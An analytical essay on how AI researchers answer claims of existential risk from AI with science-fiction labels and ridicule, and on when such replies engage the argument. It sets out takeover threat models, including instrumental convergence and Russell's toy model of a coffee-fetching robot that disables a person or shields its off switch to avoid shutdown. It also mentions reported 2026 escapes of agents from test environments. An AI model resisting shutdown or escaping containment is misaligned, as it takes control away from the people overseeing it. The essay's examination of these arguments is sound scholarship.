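# Science-fiction labels, ridicule and cult comparisons in researchers' replies to AI risk claims

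## AI risk claims and the researchers who answer them

An AI risk claim is a claim that advanced AI could cause human extinction, a comparable catastrophe or a lasting loss of human control. Several of the field's most decorated researchers make such claims. Others with comparable records reject them, and some of these critics call the claims science fiction, laugh at them, or compare those who make them to followers of a religion or cult.

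In *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, an interview for the French newspaper Libération, Cerf (2026) asked Jordan, a machine-learning pioneer and emeritus professor at Berkeley, why Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio warn of extinction. Hinton won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science. Jordan granted that Bengio at least works directly on safety, but remarked that Hinton had never created a company that offers real services to real people. He summarized Hinton as reasoning that we have worked out how the brain functions, that we can reproduce it in silicon, copy it at will and pool what the copies learn, and that the resulting growth ends in superintelligence, a system far better than humans at nearly everything. Jordan found none of these steps credible and said, "Here, we're in the land of science fiction."

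In his answer, Jordan summarizes an argument, comments on the arguer's career, gives a verdict and applies a label. He gives no reason against any particular step, although he may well have reasons. Replies like this raise three questions. What does ridicule do among scientists, who expect one another to settle disagreements with reasons? When does the comparison with fiction make a fair point about evidence? How do such replies affect open discussion among researchers? It helps to start with the argument itself and the objections that a joke might be replacing.

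### The argument in four premises

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, distinguish two routes by which AI might lead to extinction. On one, people cause the disaster, by accident or on purpose, for instance by using AI to design a pathogen. On the other, the AI system itself pursues goals that clash with human interests. The science-fiction label usually lands on this second route, and the reasoning behind it comes down to four premises:

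1. AI systems may come to exceed human abilities across most tasks.
2. Their goals may differ from the goals their makers or users intended.
3. Systems with very different final goals would seek some of the same means, such as resources and staying switched on.
4. Humans may fail to correct such systems before the systems can resist correction.

If all four hold, AI systems could take control away from humans for good, or kill them.

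The idea behind the first premise goes back at least to the mathematician Irving John Good, who suggested in 1965 that a machine able to improve its own intelligence could enter a cycle in which each improvement speeds up the next. Slow progress past human ability would also satisfy the premise, while leaving people more time to react.

Researchers call the second premise misalignment, meaning that an AI system pursues goals other than those its makers or users intended. It can arise without malice or malfunction, because people find it hard to write down exactly what they want. Swoboda and colleagues illustrate this with the story of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and found that his food did too.

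The third premise is the thesis of instrumental convergence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A final goal is whatever a system ultimately aims at, and an instrumental goal matters only as a means to it. Some instrumental goals serve almost any final goal, and Swoboda and colleagues list self-preservation, acquiring resources, improving one's own cognition and keeping one's present goals unchanged. In Bostrom's best-known illustration, which Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity's end* retells, an advanced AI told to make as many paper clips as possible ends up turning the Earth into paper clip factories. It has nothing against people, but they are in the way, and it can make no paper clips if someone switches it off. Without this premise, a maker could recall a misaligned system like any other faulty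 product, whereas the premise implies that the system would resist being recalled.

On the fourth premise, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, asks in NDTV's *Can AI Destroy Humanity?* how you retain power forever over entities more powerful than yourself. He describes a slow way to lose it, in which offices, governments and universities hand over one task after another until people can no longer do the work themselves, and a fast way, in which machines come to see humans as a threat and act. In one of his examples of the fast way, which could easily remind listeners of films, machines block the sun's radiation for a few days.

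The argument needs all four premises, so its support for the conclusion depends on how likely they are to hold together. Someone who gives each premise a 50 percent chance, assuming the ones before it hold, gets about 6 percent for all four. At 80 percent each, the total is about 41 percent. Someone who gives instrumental convergence a 1 percent chance gets at most 1 percent, whatever probabilities they give the other premises. Two researchers can therefore agree on the form of the argument and still reach very different probabilities.

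### The main objections

The most common objection is that the danger is too far off to matter. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, made a version of it in Seoul on October 12, 2026. According to the Korean reporter 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, he said that AI taking over the world is only science fiction. He argued that present systems are not smart enough to control humanity, and that outside mathematics and software they mostly replay knowledge people have already accumulated. He also said that because AI improves gradually, in many areas, no superhuman ruler will appear overnight. These are reasons to doubt the first premise and that humans would run out of time. But even a danger twenty years away deserves work today if the control problem would take that long to solve.

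Others say that AI systems lack drives of their own. One respondent to the survey in Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) wrote that large language models "are non-agential and have no intrinsic motivations or objectives." Defenders of the risk argument answer that instrumental convergence requires no instinct, only a system that pursues some goal consistently and plans ahead. The disagreement is therefore over whether future systems will pursue goals across long stretches of work or only respond to what people ask.

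A third group trusts human checks. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a malevolent and tamperproof computer is "don't build one." Blake Richards and co-authors argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would depend on people for energy, chips and data centers until someone had automated the whole economy, which gives people many chances to stop. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether humans wouldn't notice the danger and turn the computers off, though by 2023 he too was warning of existential risk, mainly from malicious use. Swoboda and colleagues accept that people can decide not to build such a system, but they put little trust in later checks, since a superintelligence would by definition plan and persuade better than the people guarding it. Their objection fails if no system ever gets that far ahead, because people could then still turn the computers off.

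Swoboda and colleagues also examine a related objection, that the danger comes from careless, greedy or malicious people, so society should work on those failings and need not devote many resources to takeover scenarios. They reply that if every technological harm counts as a human failing, this advice is true but uninformative, and that finding out which failings matter most may require studying takeover scenarios.

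The last objection is that talk of extinction distracts from harm AI is doing now. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher, has called the talk a diversion, and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute says it takes the focus away from things that matter at present. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the objection as a claim that extinction talk feeds hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy, and steers politicians toward hypothetical systems. They find little evidence for this. The success of ChatGPT explains the investment more simply, and California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems while vetoing one aimed at catastrophic risk. They concede some trade-off, since removing bias from training data, for example, may do nothing to prevent an AI takeover. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open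 letter asking for a six-month pause in AI development, so the group is not neutral. The distraction objection concerns how society should direct its attention, so it could be entirely correct even if all four premises were true.

### How researchers divide

Field, then a fellow at the Cambridge ERA:AI program, surveyed AI experts to find out which of these objections they hold. He emailed about 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and received 111 answers (roughly 10 percent). Two thirds of respondents were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent were AI safety researchers. He based the survey statements on the most frequent objections in transcripts of 42 interviews that the researcher Vael Gates had conducted with AI experts. Respondents rated their agreement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). In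 the survey, "AGI," or artificial general intelligence, meant AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

| Statement | Agree (all) | Mean, safety researchers | Mean, academics | Mean, industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
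| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The answers fell into two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that risks are overstated and that an off switch would be enough, and they wanted AGI sooner. People who saw it as a potentially uncontrollable agent expected it to have self-preservation drives and favored caution. Field also found that 63 percent of all respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, while 21 percent knew it well or fairly well. For the alignment problem in general, 47 percent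 knew it well or fairly well.

Field suggests from this that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the literature than from disagreement with it. His data support a weaker claim, that the less people knew about instrumental convergence, the more they agreed that risks are overstated and that we can always turn AIs off. These correlations (0.23 and 0.30 in size) account for only 5 to 9 percent of the variation in those answers. The cause could also run the other way, since people who find the subject silly have little reason to read about it. Field also gave each respondent one of four short passages to read, three of them warnings about technology, and opinions barely changed. With 87 people spread over the four passages, he could have missed a modest effect, but a large one should have shown up.

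The 77 percent figure could be off by about eight points even if the sample were random, and it was far from random. Field recruited most of the safety researchers through his own fellowship, and people interested in the topic may have been more likely to reply. The wording is also broad, since "catastrophic risks" can include terrorists with AI-designed pathogens as well as machines that escape control. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them agreed both that researchers should be concerned and that the risks are generally overstated. Those two views are compatible, but the 77 percent is not the share of experts who accept the four premises.

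In a much larger survey, a team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries one open question: "What worries you most about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 answers by hand, as Karanam describes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* Malicious use came first, at 10.6 percent, ahead of misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and effects on jobs (7.1). The alignment and control of AI accounted for 4.0 percent and existential risk for 3.4 percent. Some respondents mentioned films unprompted. One was not worried about a rogue superintelligence "in a HAL9000-like or SkyNet-like scenario" but feared what people do with much more stupid AI.

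Karanam takes the result as a corrective to extinction headlines, and it is one as a measure of priorities. The sample is far bigger and more international than Field's, and the open question let respondents answer without prompting. But the word "most" limits what can be concluded from the numbers. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent and expects misinformation to do damage every day might well name misinformation. The 3.4 percent is a share of people naming their top worry, and it doesn't measure how probable the rest think a catastrophe is.

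Origo's *A mesterséges intelligencia robotjai hamarosan eltörlik az emberiséget a Föld színéről* (2026) reports that a survey that did ask for probabilities produced a figure of 5 percent for human extinction from more than 2,700 AI specialists. Katja Grace, one of its researchers, said that the disagreement among experts is more about whether the risk is 1 percent or 20 percent. The survey's 5 percent and Karanam's 3.4 percent measure different things and should not be compared directly. All three surveys are consistent with most researchers giving some weight to catastrophe, few putting it first, and a large minority thinking others exaggerate it.

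### The debate in late 2026

The three surveys describe opinion before the events of 2026. That summer, AI agents broke out of test environments, which gave both sides new material. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a public warning, and millions of people learned that researchers routinely estimate the probability of human extinction. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* lists estimates of 10 to 20 percent from Hinton and over 10 percent within a decade from Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic. By November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) had reported a new survey of AI researchers in which more than half favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. This is less of a change than it sounds, because 49 percent of Field's sample had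 already said that AGI should come "eventually, but not soon" or never, though the two questions differ.

Leading figures in AI still disagree about its risks. In November Paul Christiano, a safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, told an audience that an AI accident was the most likely reason most of them would die, according to The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026). A few weeks earlier Jensen Huang, who is chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia and not a researcher, had dismissed Hinton's estimate, saying, "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific." Hinton replied, according to Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026), that nobody can accurately calculate the risk of a technology that has never existed before, and that Nvidia profits from rapid development. The first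 point also applies to Hinton's own 10 percent estimate, which is a judgment rather than a measurement.

LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was "completely deluded" and that the effective altruists working in AI labs, members of a philanthropic movement preoccupied with AI risk, suffered from "paranoia." He also gave an engineering explanation for the summer's incidents, saying that the agents had done exactly what people asked and that the sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to contain them, were leaky and horribly designed.

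## Telling ridicule apart from an objection

Many replies to AI risk claims mix insults with engineering explanations, as LeCun did in a single interview. Ridicule means presenting a claim or its author as laughable, whether or not the speaker also gives a reason. Engagement means identifying a premise or inference of the argument and giving a reason to reject or doubt it. Whether a remark is rude or polite therefore doesn't determine whether it is engagement.

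### Dismissal and refutation

Logicians call the mistake of thinking a claim false because it sounds laughable an "appeal to ridicule." Suppose one person says that the continents once formed a single landmass, and another replies that a giant laser must have cut it up. The joke depends on the idea that only a laser could split a continent, which the first speaker never said. Listeners then doubt the original claim because the laser is absurd.

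A columnist did something similar after Coxon's resignation. In Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?*, he wrote that the extinction claims, applied to AI products now on the market, were "laughable on their face," and told readers that autocorrect would not exterminate humanity. But Coxon and Hubinger were warning about superintelligence, which nobody has built yet, so the joke doesn't address their claim.

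Pooh-poohing means dismissing an argument as unworthy of consideration, and it doesn't have to be funny. To appeal to the stone is to call a claim absurd without saying why. The name comes from a story about the eighteenth-century English writer Samuel Johnson. When James Boswell remarked that nobody could refute Bishop Berkeley's theory that matter does not exist and everything is an idea in some mind, Johnson kicked a large stone and said, "I refute it thus." Berkeley never denied that stones feel hard, so on the usual reading the kick did not refute his theory. Some scholars have since defended Johnson and found a subtler point in the kick, so a dismissal that looks empty may still contain an argument.

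Like ridicule, reductio ad absurdum ends in absurdity, but others can check its reasoning. It starts from the opponent's own premises, derives a consequence that is contradictory or plainly false, and concludes that at least one premise is false. For example, if there were a largest whole number, adding 1 would give a larger one, so there is no largest whole number. A critic could try the same move on instrumental convergence. If capable agents with almost any goal sought power without limit, the ablest humans would do so too. Most of them don't, so the thesis is false or needs a further condition. A defender could dispute a specific step, the inference from capable agents to humans, by answering that people have many goals that hold one another in check and live among equals who can punish them.

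Critics sometimes reject an argument because its conclusion seems incredible, without knowing which premise fails. This can be reasonable. Someone shown a proof that 1 equals 2 can assume it contains an error before finding it, because the evidence against the conclusion is overwhelming. Nobody has evidence that strong about what AI will do in the coming decades, so incredulity alone counts for much less against claims about AI risk.

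### Where a belief comes from

Other replies explain why people believe the claim without addressing whether it is true. A speaker who concludes from this explanation alone that the belief is false commits the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a reverie about a snake seizing its own tail. Dreams are a poor guide to chemistry, but later evidence confirmed the ring. Similarly, someone who first got the idea of hostile machines from a film may still be right about them.

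A debunking argument concludes, more modestly, that a belief is unsupported because its holders would hold it whether or not it were true. Similarly, a thermometer stuck at 20 degrees gives no evidence of a room's temperature, even if the room is at 20 degrees. Such an argument is sound if its explanation of the belief is correct, the same process would have produced the belief even if it were false, and the belief has no independent support.

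Probability makes the second condition precise. Suppose a listener gives an extinction claim a 5 percent chance and then learns that most of the staff at an AI company believe it. If the staff would be equally likely to believe the claim whether or not it was true, the listener should stay at 5 percent. If they would be three times as likely to believe it if it were true, the odds triple from 1:19 to 3:19, or about 14 percent. Evidence that the staff have some bias lowers that factor of three, but it must lower the factor to one to debunk their belief completely.

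In Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Philip Ball bases his argument on where Coxon's and Hubinger's claims come from. He complains that journalists hardly examined this and assumed that the people who make the technology must know best. He says technology companies have drawn on a long history of stories about intelligent machines to cultivate a myth of super-smart men whose creations nobody else can understand, and that the companies now seem to believe it themselves.

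This is a sound warning about testimony, since skill at building language models does not make someone an authority on extinction. But it is incomplete as a debunking argument. Company culture might explain what Anthropic's staff believe, but it explains less well why Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, made the same case in 2014, or why Russell makes it at Berkeley. Anyone can also examine the four premises without trusting anyone. The debunking argument is strongest against bare probability estimates such as Hubinger's, which outsiders have to take largely on trust.

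Looking into a claim's background can still turn up a real objection. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil reviewed the tacit assumptions behind claims of existential risk from AI, which they describe as centered on the idea of power-seeking intelligences that seize control of infrastructure or of humanity as a whole. Tracing that idea to an old novel would prove nothing, but critics would have a premise to dispute if they showed that the argument depends on it without stating it.

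### A test in four steps

These distinctions yield a procedure for sorting replies:

1. Find the complete remark and remove the joke, including labels, comparisons and adjectives about people.
2. Write down what remains as a plain statement.
3. Ask which premise of the risk argument the statement denies: superhuman ability, misalignment, instrumental convergence or the failure of human correction. The statement may instead deny that these premises lead to extinction, or that the danger deserves work now.
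4. Ask whether the speaker gives a reason for the statement, in the same place or elsewhere.

If removing the joke from a remark leaves nothing, the remark is only ridicule. If it leaves a claim without a reason, the speaker has taken a position but not supported it. If it leaves a claim with a reason, the speaker is engaging with the argument, even if the wording is unkind or the reason is bad.

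### The test applied

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese web company Baidu, made the best-known joke of this kind in 2015. Jezebel reported it in *The case against killer robots*, which Siegel (2015) listed on the robotics site Robohub that February. Ng told an interviewer that he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars." He immediately explained that Mars might be overcrowded in a few hundred years, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now," and that evil AI was likewise perhaps hundreds or thousands of years away.

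Without the Mars comparison, Ng's remark still contains the claims that dangerous AI is centuries off and that nobody can usefully prepare for it yet. Ng did not deny any of the four premises, and he allowed that some AI might one day turn evil. He thought the danger did not deserve work in 2015 and said why, so the remark passes the test as an argument about timing.

Andrew Ng repeated the joke with different reasons. In a Quora answer, which HuffPost republished as *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, he added that humans had not even landed on Mars and that AI was still very limited. By 2017 he was also saying that he saw no clear path to AI becoming sentient, meaning able to feel or experience things (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2017). This is a weaker reply, because a system can pursue a goal and resist interruption without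 feeling anything.

*AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) quotes a rejoinder to the Mars comparison. The rejoinder is that nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, whereas companies and governments already spend heavily on making AI more capable. On this view, a better analogy would be a plan to move everyone to Mars "with no consideration for what we might breathe, drink, or eat." This addresses the suggestion that the danger is remote from anything people are doing, but not Ng's point that he could see no productive way to work on the problem. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy answer a similar point by citing the many publications on AI safety, but the number of papers does not settle whether they help. Ng's reasoning about timing also relied on the limits of the AI of his day, so anyone who repeats the joke in 2026 needs a new estimate.

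In 2023, MIT Technology Review quoted Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, as saying there is "no more evidence now than there was in 1950" that AI will pose existential risks, and then, "Ghost stories are contagious—it’s really exciting and stimulating to be afraid." The Living Library and Low (2023) both reproduce the two remarks, but the extract in OODA Loop has only the one about ghost stories.

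Whittaker's two sentences together make a debunking argument, in which the evidence has not improved and the thrill of fear explains why belief has spread anyway. Without the sentence about evidence, only the claim about fear remains, and a reader could fairly object that a frightening story may be true. A critic who had seen only the shortened quotation would accuse Whittaker of a fallacy that the editing introduced.

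Taken literally, the full argument's claim about 1950 is still too strong. No machine in 1950 could hold a conversation, and machines that now can are some evidence that AI may come to exceed human abilities. A narrower claim, that by mid-2023 there was little direct evidence of AI systems seeking power on their own account, would have been much easier to defend.

Colin Fraser, a data scientist who has worked at Meta and is known for catching language models in mistakes, reportedly said in 2026 that such models "just don't have that dog in them." The exact wording and setting are unconfirmed, so the test can apply only to the sentence as reported. In American slang, to have that dog in you is to have the will to fight, so the remark means that language models have no drive of their own. If that is true, and stays true of their successors, they will not compete with people for resources or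 resist being switched off. The remark therefore denies instrumental convergence for this kind of system, but it gives no reason.

Fraser does argue at length elsewhere. The interviewer in Cognitive Resonance's *how to outwit generative ai* calls his essays some of the most helpful explanations of how generative AI works. The interview covers why models hallucinate, or make things up, and the tasks Fraser uses to outwit them. Those subjects mostly concern how capable the models are, so they do not automatically supply the missing reason about drives. His material could be used to build one, for example that a program which only produces plausible text has nothing to protect. Defenders of the risk argument would answer that a model working on a long task has a goal while it works, and that switching it off would end the work.

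Pinker is a clearer case of someone who jokes in one place and argues in another. His social media posts frustrated the blogger Scott Alexander, who challenged him to a debate. Pinker replied with an open letter that listed reasoned objections and apologized for any inadvertent offense. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander promised to answer the "meaty arguments" first and impugn Pinker's honor afterward.

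Pinker argues that intelligence is not a single quantity that can rise without limit. He says every intelligent system solves some problems and not others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander replied that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that at some point they will pass humans. This is a good answer to anyone who says that AI systems cannot be ranked, but by itself it does not settle how much the need for slow physical experiments would hold back a system that had passed us. Alexander's letter is also full of jokes, including one about a duel. It would be wrong to dismiss either writer's case as ridicule because of Pinker's posts or Alexander's jokes, although people who saw only the posts got no argument from them.

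Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the cybersecurity company SentinelOne and a member of OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, told Gulf News in 2026 that the doomsday arguments "don't really hold water." He called them "sci-fi" and "enticing to a certain childish style of thinking," and added that they tempt the leading AI companies because they help with recruiting. Apart from the labels, he rejects the arguments, comments on the people they persuade and makes a claim about company motives, but in these remarks he doesn't dispute a particular premise. The recruiting claim could begin a debunking argument, but it explains why companies would repeat the scenarios and does little to explain why Hinton or Bengio believes them.

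Perhaps he gave the reporter reasons that were not printed, but a reason can be stated in a sentence or two. According to the same article, researchers at the RAND Corporation, a policy institute, concluded that AI could not currently cause the use of nuclear weapons because the systems that control them have strict safeguards, and that this could change if AI became part of the decision chain. A reader can tell what would prove that conclusion wrong.

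Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, both mocks and argues in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026). He wrote it after Coxon told Cooper, a television host, that the human species might not be here in five years. Marcus refers to "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies," calls the best-known book on the subject entertaining science fiction, and writes that doomers "know not the slightest thing about how war works."

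Marcus's argument is a series of doubts, each of which stands even if the one before it fails. He does not believe machines are trying to take over, at least not now or soon. He does not think they are superintelligent yet, though he expects they eventually will be. He suggests people could unplug them. Even if a superintelligent machine had a motive and nobody unplugged it, it would still need a way to annihilate the entire species. Marcus says he has never seen anyone from the doomer camp work that out with sophistication.

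The last doubt is the most valuable, because the four premises establish at most that humans could lose control. The claim that every person on Earth would be killed needs its own argument. Coxon has conceded part of the point, writing that "it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios." Defenders usually reply that a novice can be sure of losing to a chess champion without knowing which moves will beat them. The analogy is fair about planning, but a war has no fixed board and depends on fuel, factories and distance. Losing a war also would not necessarily mean that everyone died.

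Marcus claims less than his tone suggests. His headline denies only that extinction will come by 2030, and he expects superintelligence eventually, so he has not dismissed the subject. He also defended Coxon against false stories about his career. In an earlier post, quoted in Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*, he called Coxon's account of thinking inside the companies "disconcerting (and plausible)" while disagreeing about timing. Other parts of the essay concern the consequences of the warnings, such as the charge that each one brings the companies more investment, and have no bearing on whether the warnings are correct.

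### Dismissal for lack of time

A critic might say the test asks too much. Researchers receive far more claims than they can examine, and refuting a claim usually takes longer than making it. Ng made a modest version of this point at a 2016 conference, where, according to Fortune (2016), he said he did not object to people forming committees to study killer robots, "but I don't want to be on it."

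Refusing to examine a kind of claim has a respectable precedent. In 1775 the Paris Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine proposed perpetual motion machines or methods of squaring the circle, which means constructing a square equal in area to a given circle with ruler and compass. The academy acted on a long record of failures, and it was right, although physicists had not yet formulated the conservation of energy and mathematicians did not prove the circle problem insoluble until 1882. It gave its reasons once, in public, for the whole class of submissions, so that it did not have to repeat them to every inventor.

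Limited attention therefore justifies declining to investigate a claim, but not judging whether it is true, since someone who has not looked into it has learned nothing new on that question. Ng observed this distinction in his line about committees. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the AI company Cohere, blurred it in 2023 when he called doomerism "an absurd use of our time," in the same passage as Whittaker's remark. If he meant that his company had more urgent problems, he could be right whatever the size of the risk, but "absurd" encourages listeners to conclude that there is no risk.

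Whether a quick refusal is reasonable also depends on the test used to screen out claims. "No competent person believes this" is an efficient test for perpetual motion, but it fails for AI risk claims because Hinton and Bengio make them. Large stakes alone don't oblige researchers to listen, since any crank could then demand attention by claiming a higher death toll. A busy researcher can reasonably ask for a tested premise or a spelled-out mechanism, and decline to engage until one is offered. Who carries the burden of proof when a critic goes further and declares the claim false is a separate dispute.

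Lack of time is also a poor excuse for a remark with no content. Ng said in a sentence or two that the danger was too far away to work on, and the joke was about as long.

### When the reply is bad

A critic who offers only a sneer may still have an answer, and the risk claim may still be wrong. The fallacy fallacy, as logicians call it, is inferring that a conclusion must be false because someone argued for it badly. Guerrero-Saade's printed remark gives no reason to think that the doomsday arguments fail, but they may still fail.

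A related mistake is to call an opponent's view fallacious without showing the error. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy come close to this. They sort skeptical views "by the type of mistaken thinking involved," which assumes that the skeptics are wrong, and they put objections about timing under the heading of an illusion. They do answer the objections. But they also promise to "implicitly reveal the motivations of these critics" and later write that they cannot in good faith comment on ulterior motives. The promise invites the same genetic fallacy that believers in the risk complain of when critics attribute their concern to a love of films.

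They also separate denialism, which dismisses the idea that dangers exist, from skepticism, which grants some danger but doubts its extent. This scheme sorts people by how much danger they acknowledge, not by how well they argue. A person can reject the danger entirely for a careful reason, or accept half of it and only ridicule the rest.

When a critic ridicules a claim without giving a reason, a reader should become slightly more confident in the claim, because a knowledgeable critic with plenty of room would probably mention a good objection if one were easy to find. How much more confident depends on how much room the critic had. Guerrero-Saade appears in Gulf News for only one short paragraph, so almost nothing follows from what it leaves out. An essay as long as Marcus's would be stronger evidence if it contained only jokes.

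## The Terminator comparison

In James Cameron's 1984 film *The Terminator*, a military computer system called Skynet starts a nuclear war and sends machines to hunt down the survivors. People now use the film's title as shorthand for calling an AI risk claim science fiction, and Yann LeCun has done so since before 2019. He is the fullest case to examine because he has also given his reasons, in an essay, in interviews and in a written debate with people who disagree with him.

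### The 2019 essay

In Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator*, which appeared on September 26, 2019, LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador wrote that people "dramatically overestimate" the threat of an accidental AI takeover. They began with two fictional computers. HAL, in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, turns on a spaceship's crew to preserve itself, and Skynet becomes self-aware and starts its war. Their case that real systems would do neither has three premises and a conclusion:

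1. An AI system would take over of its own accord only if it had a drive to dominate or an instinct to survive.
2. Animals have such drives because natural selection favored them. Intelligence is only a means to a goal and does not create the drives.
3. AI systems did not go through natural selection.
4. Therefore AI systems lack these drives and will serve whatever goals people set for them.

LeCun and Zador used examples from zoology to argue that intelligence and the urge to dominate are separate. Female Asian elephants are among the cleverest animals and live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males fight over mates. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance. LeCun and Zador concluded that the urge to dominate goes with testosterone more than with intelligence. These examples are a good answer to the claim that a machine will want power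 simply because it is clever.

Their conclusion depends on evolution being the only possible source of such behavior, which they don't show. Birds have wings because flight helped their ancestors survive. Aircraft did not evolve, but they have wings too, because heavy objects need lift to stay in the air. A machine might likewise come to protect itself because staying switched on helps it reach its goal. This is the claim of instrumental convergence, which denies that a takeover requires a drive to dominate.

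The premise that AI did not evolve may also stop being true. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) discusses a warning from the biologists Eörs Szathmáry and Viktor Müller and the AI researcher Luc Steels that "evolvable AI," meaning systems that could evolve, might become dangerous long before it reached human-level intelligence. LeCun and Zador's own reasoning implies that AI systems could develop survival instincts if people let them copy themselves, vary and compete.

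LeCun and Zador also wrote that the novelist Isaac Asimov had recognized that intelligence can serve any goal when he proposed his First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to harm a human. But many of Asimov's robot stories are about the ways his laws go wrong. LeCun and Zador still expected people to turn AI into weapons, and allowed that armies of superintelligent robots might one day fight World War III. They claimed that the robots would remain under human command, so that "we will have only ourselves to blame."

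### The coffee robot

LeCun shared the essay on Facebook, and *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange that followed in the comments. Elliot Olds pointed out that an AI whose goal was to make as much money as possible on the stock market would resist shutdown, because shutdown would stop it from making money. Stuart Russell then reduced the point to a toy Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of an agent that picks actions to collect rewards. A robot gets its only reward from fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person.

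Suppose the coffee is worth 1, and the person would switch the robot off before the coffee arrives with probability *p*. The robot can expect a reward of 1 − *p* if it leaves the person alone and 1 if it presses the button, so pressing is better whenever *p* is above zero, however small. The robot protects itself even though Russell put no hatred, ambition or survival instinct into the model.

LeCun gave five replies:

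1. Once the coffee has arrived, the robot has no further reason to protect itself, and people can turn it off.
2. Only someone "unbelievably stupid" would give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguards.
3. Only an incompetent designer would leave out a way to add new terms to the objective when the machine misbehaves.
4. Physics limits even the most intelligent machine, and people could attack it. A virus is far less intelligent than a person and can still kill one.
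5. A second machine designed only to stop the rogue one would win, given similar computing power, because specialized machines beat general ones.

LeCun's point about safeguards fits easily into Russell's model. If pressing the button carries a penalty *c*, the robot can expect 1 − *c* from pressing it, so it will press only if *c* is smaller than *p*. Since *p* cannot exceed 1, any penalty above 1 will always stop it. Russell's conclusion therefore holds for the robot he described, but a designer could build a different one, as LeCun said.

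But the penalty covers only that button. Zador suggested that an all-powerful robot would not need to kill anyone, since it could put an impenetrable force field around its off switch. In the model, the force field brings the full reward with no penalty, so the robot would choose it. Russell answered that a robot nobody can ever switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid. Designers would have to foresee every route to the same result. Richard Mallah, another participant, thought there were too many caveats to write into an objective one by one, and that companies had strong reasons to sell AI before it was safe enough.

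Zador's better objection was that people would retaliate. If people would have probability *q* of stopping the robot after an attack, its expected payoff from attacking is 1 − *q*, and it will attack only if *q* is smaller than *p*. A weak robot would therefore not attack, but *q* falls as robots become more capable, so the threat of retaliation works best on the least dangerous robots.

LeCun's other replies also have limits. A robot that stops protecting itself after delivering the coffee still protects itself until then, and Olds's stock trader never finishes its job. A mechanism for changing the objective works only if the machine lets people use it, and a machine that would fetch less coffee under the new objective has a reason to refuse. Yoshua Bengio, who moderated much of the discussion, took Russell to mean that armed defender robots could also be misaligned. LeCun answered that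 these robots would resemble police officers with jurisdiction only over AI systems.

Both sides were rude. Russell said in Vanity Fair that people had explained the point to LeCun "in very simple terms," and LeCun complained that Russell had called him stupid. Russell summed up Zador's objection as a claim that 2 + 2 is not 4 because one of the 2s might have been a 3. LeCun said instrumental convergence would matter only in a "fantasy world" where people were smart enough to design superintelligent machines but "ridiculously stupid" enough to give them moronic objectives.

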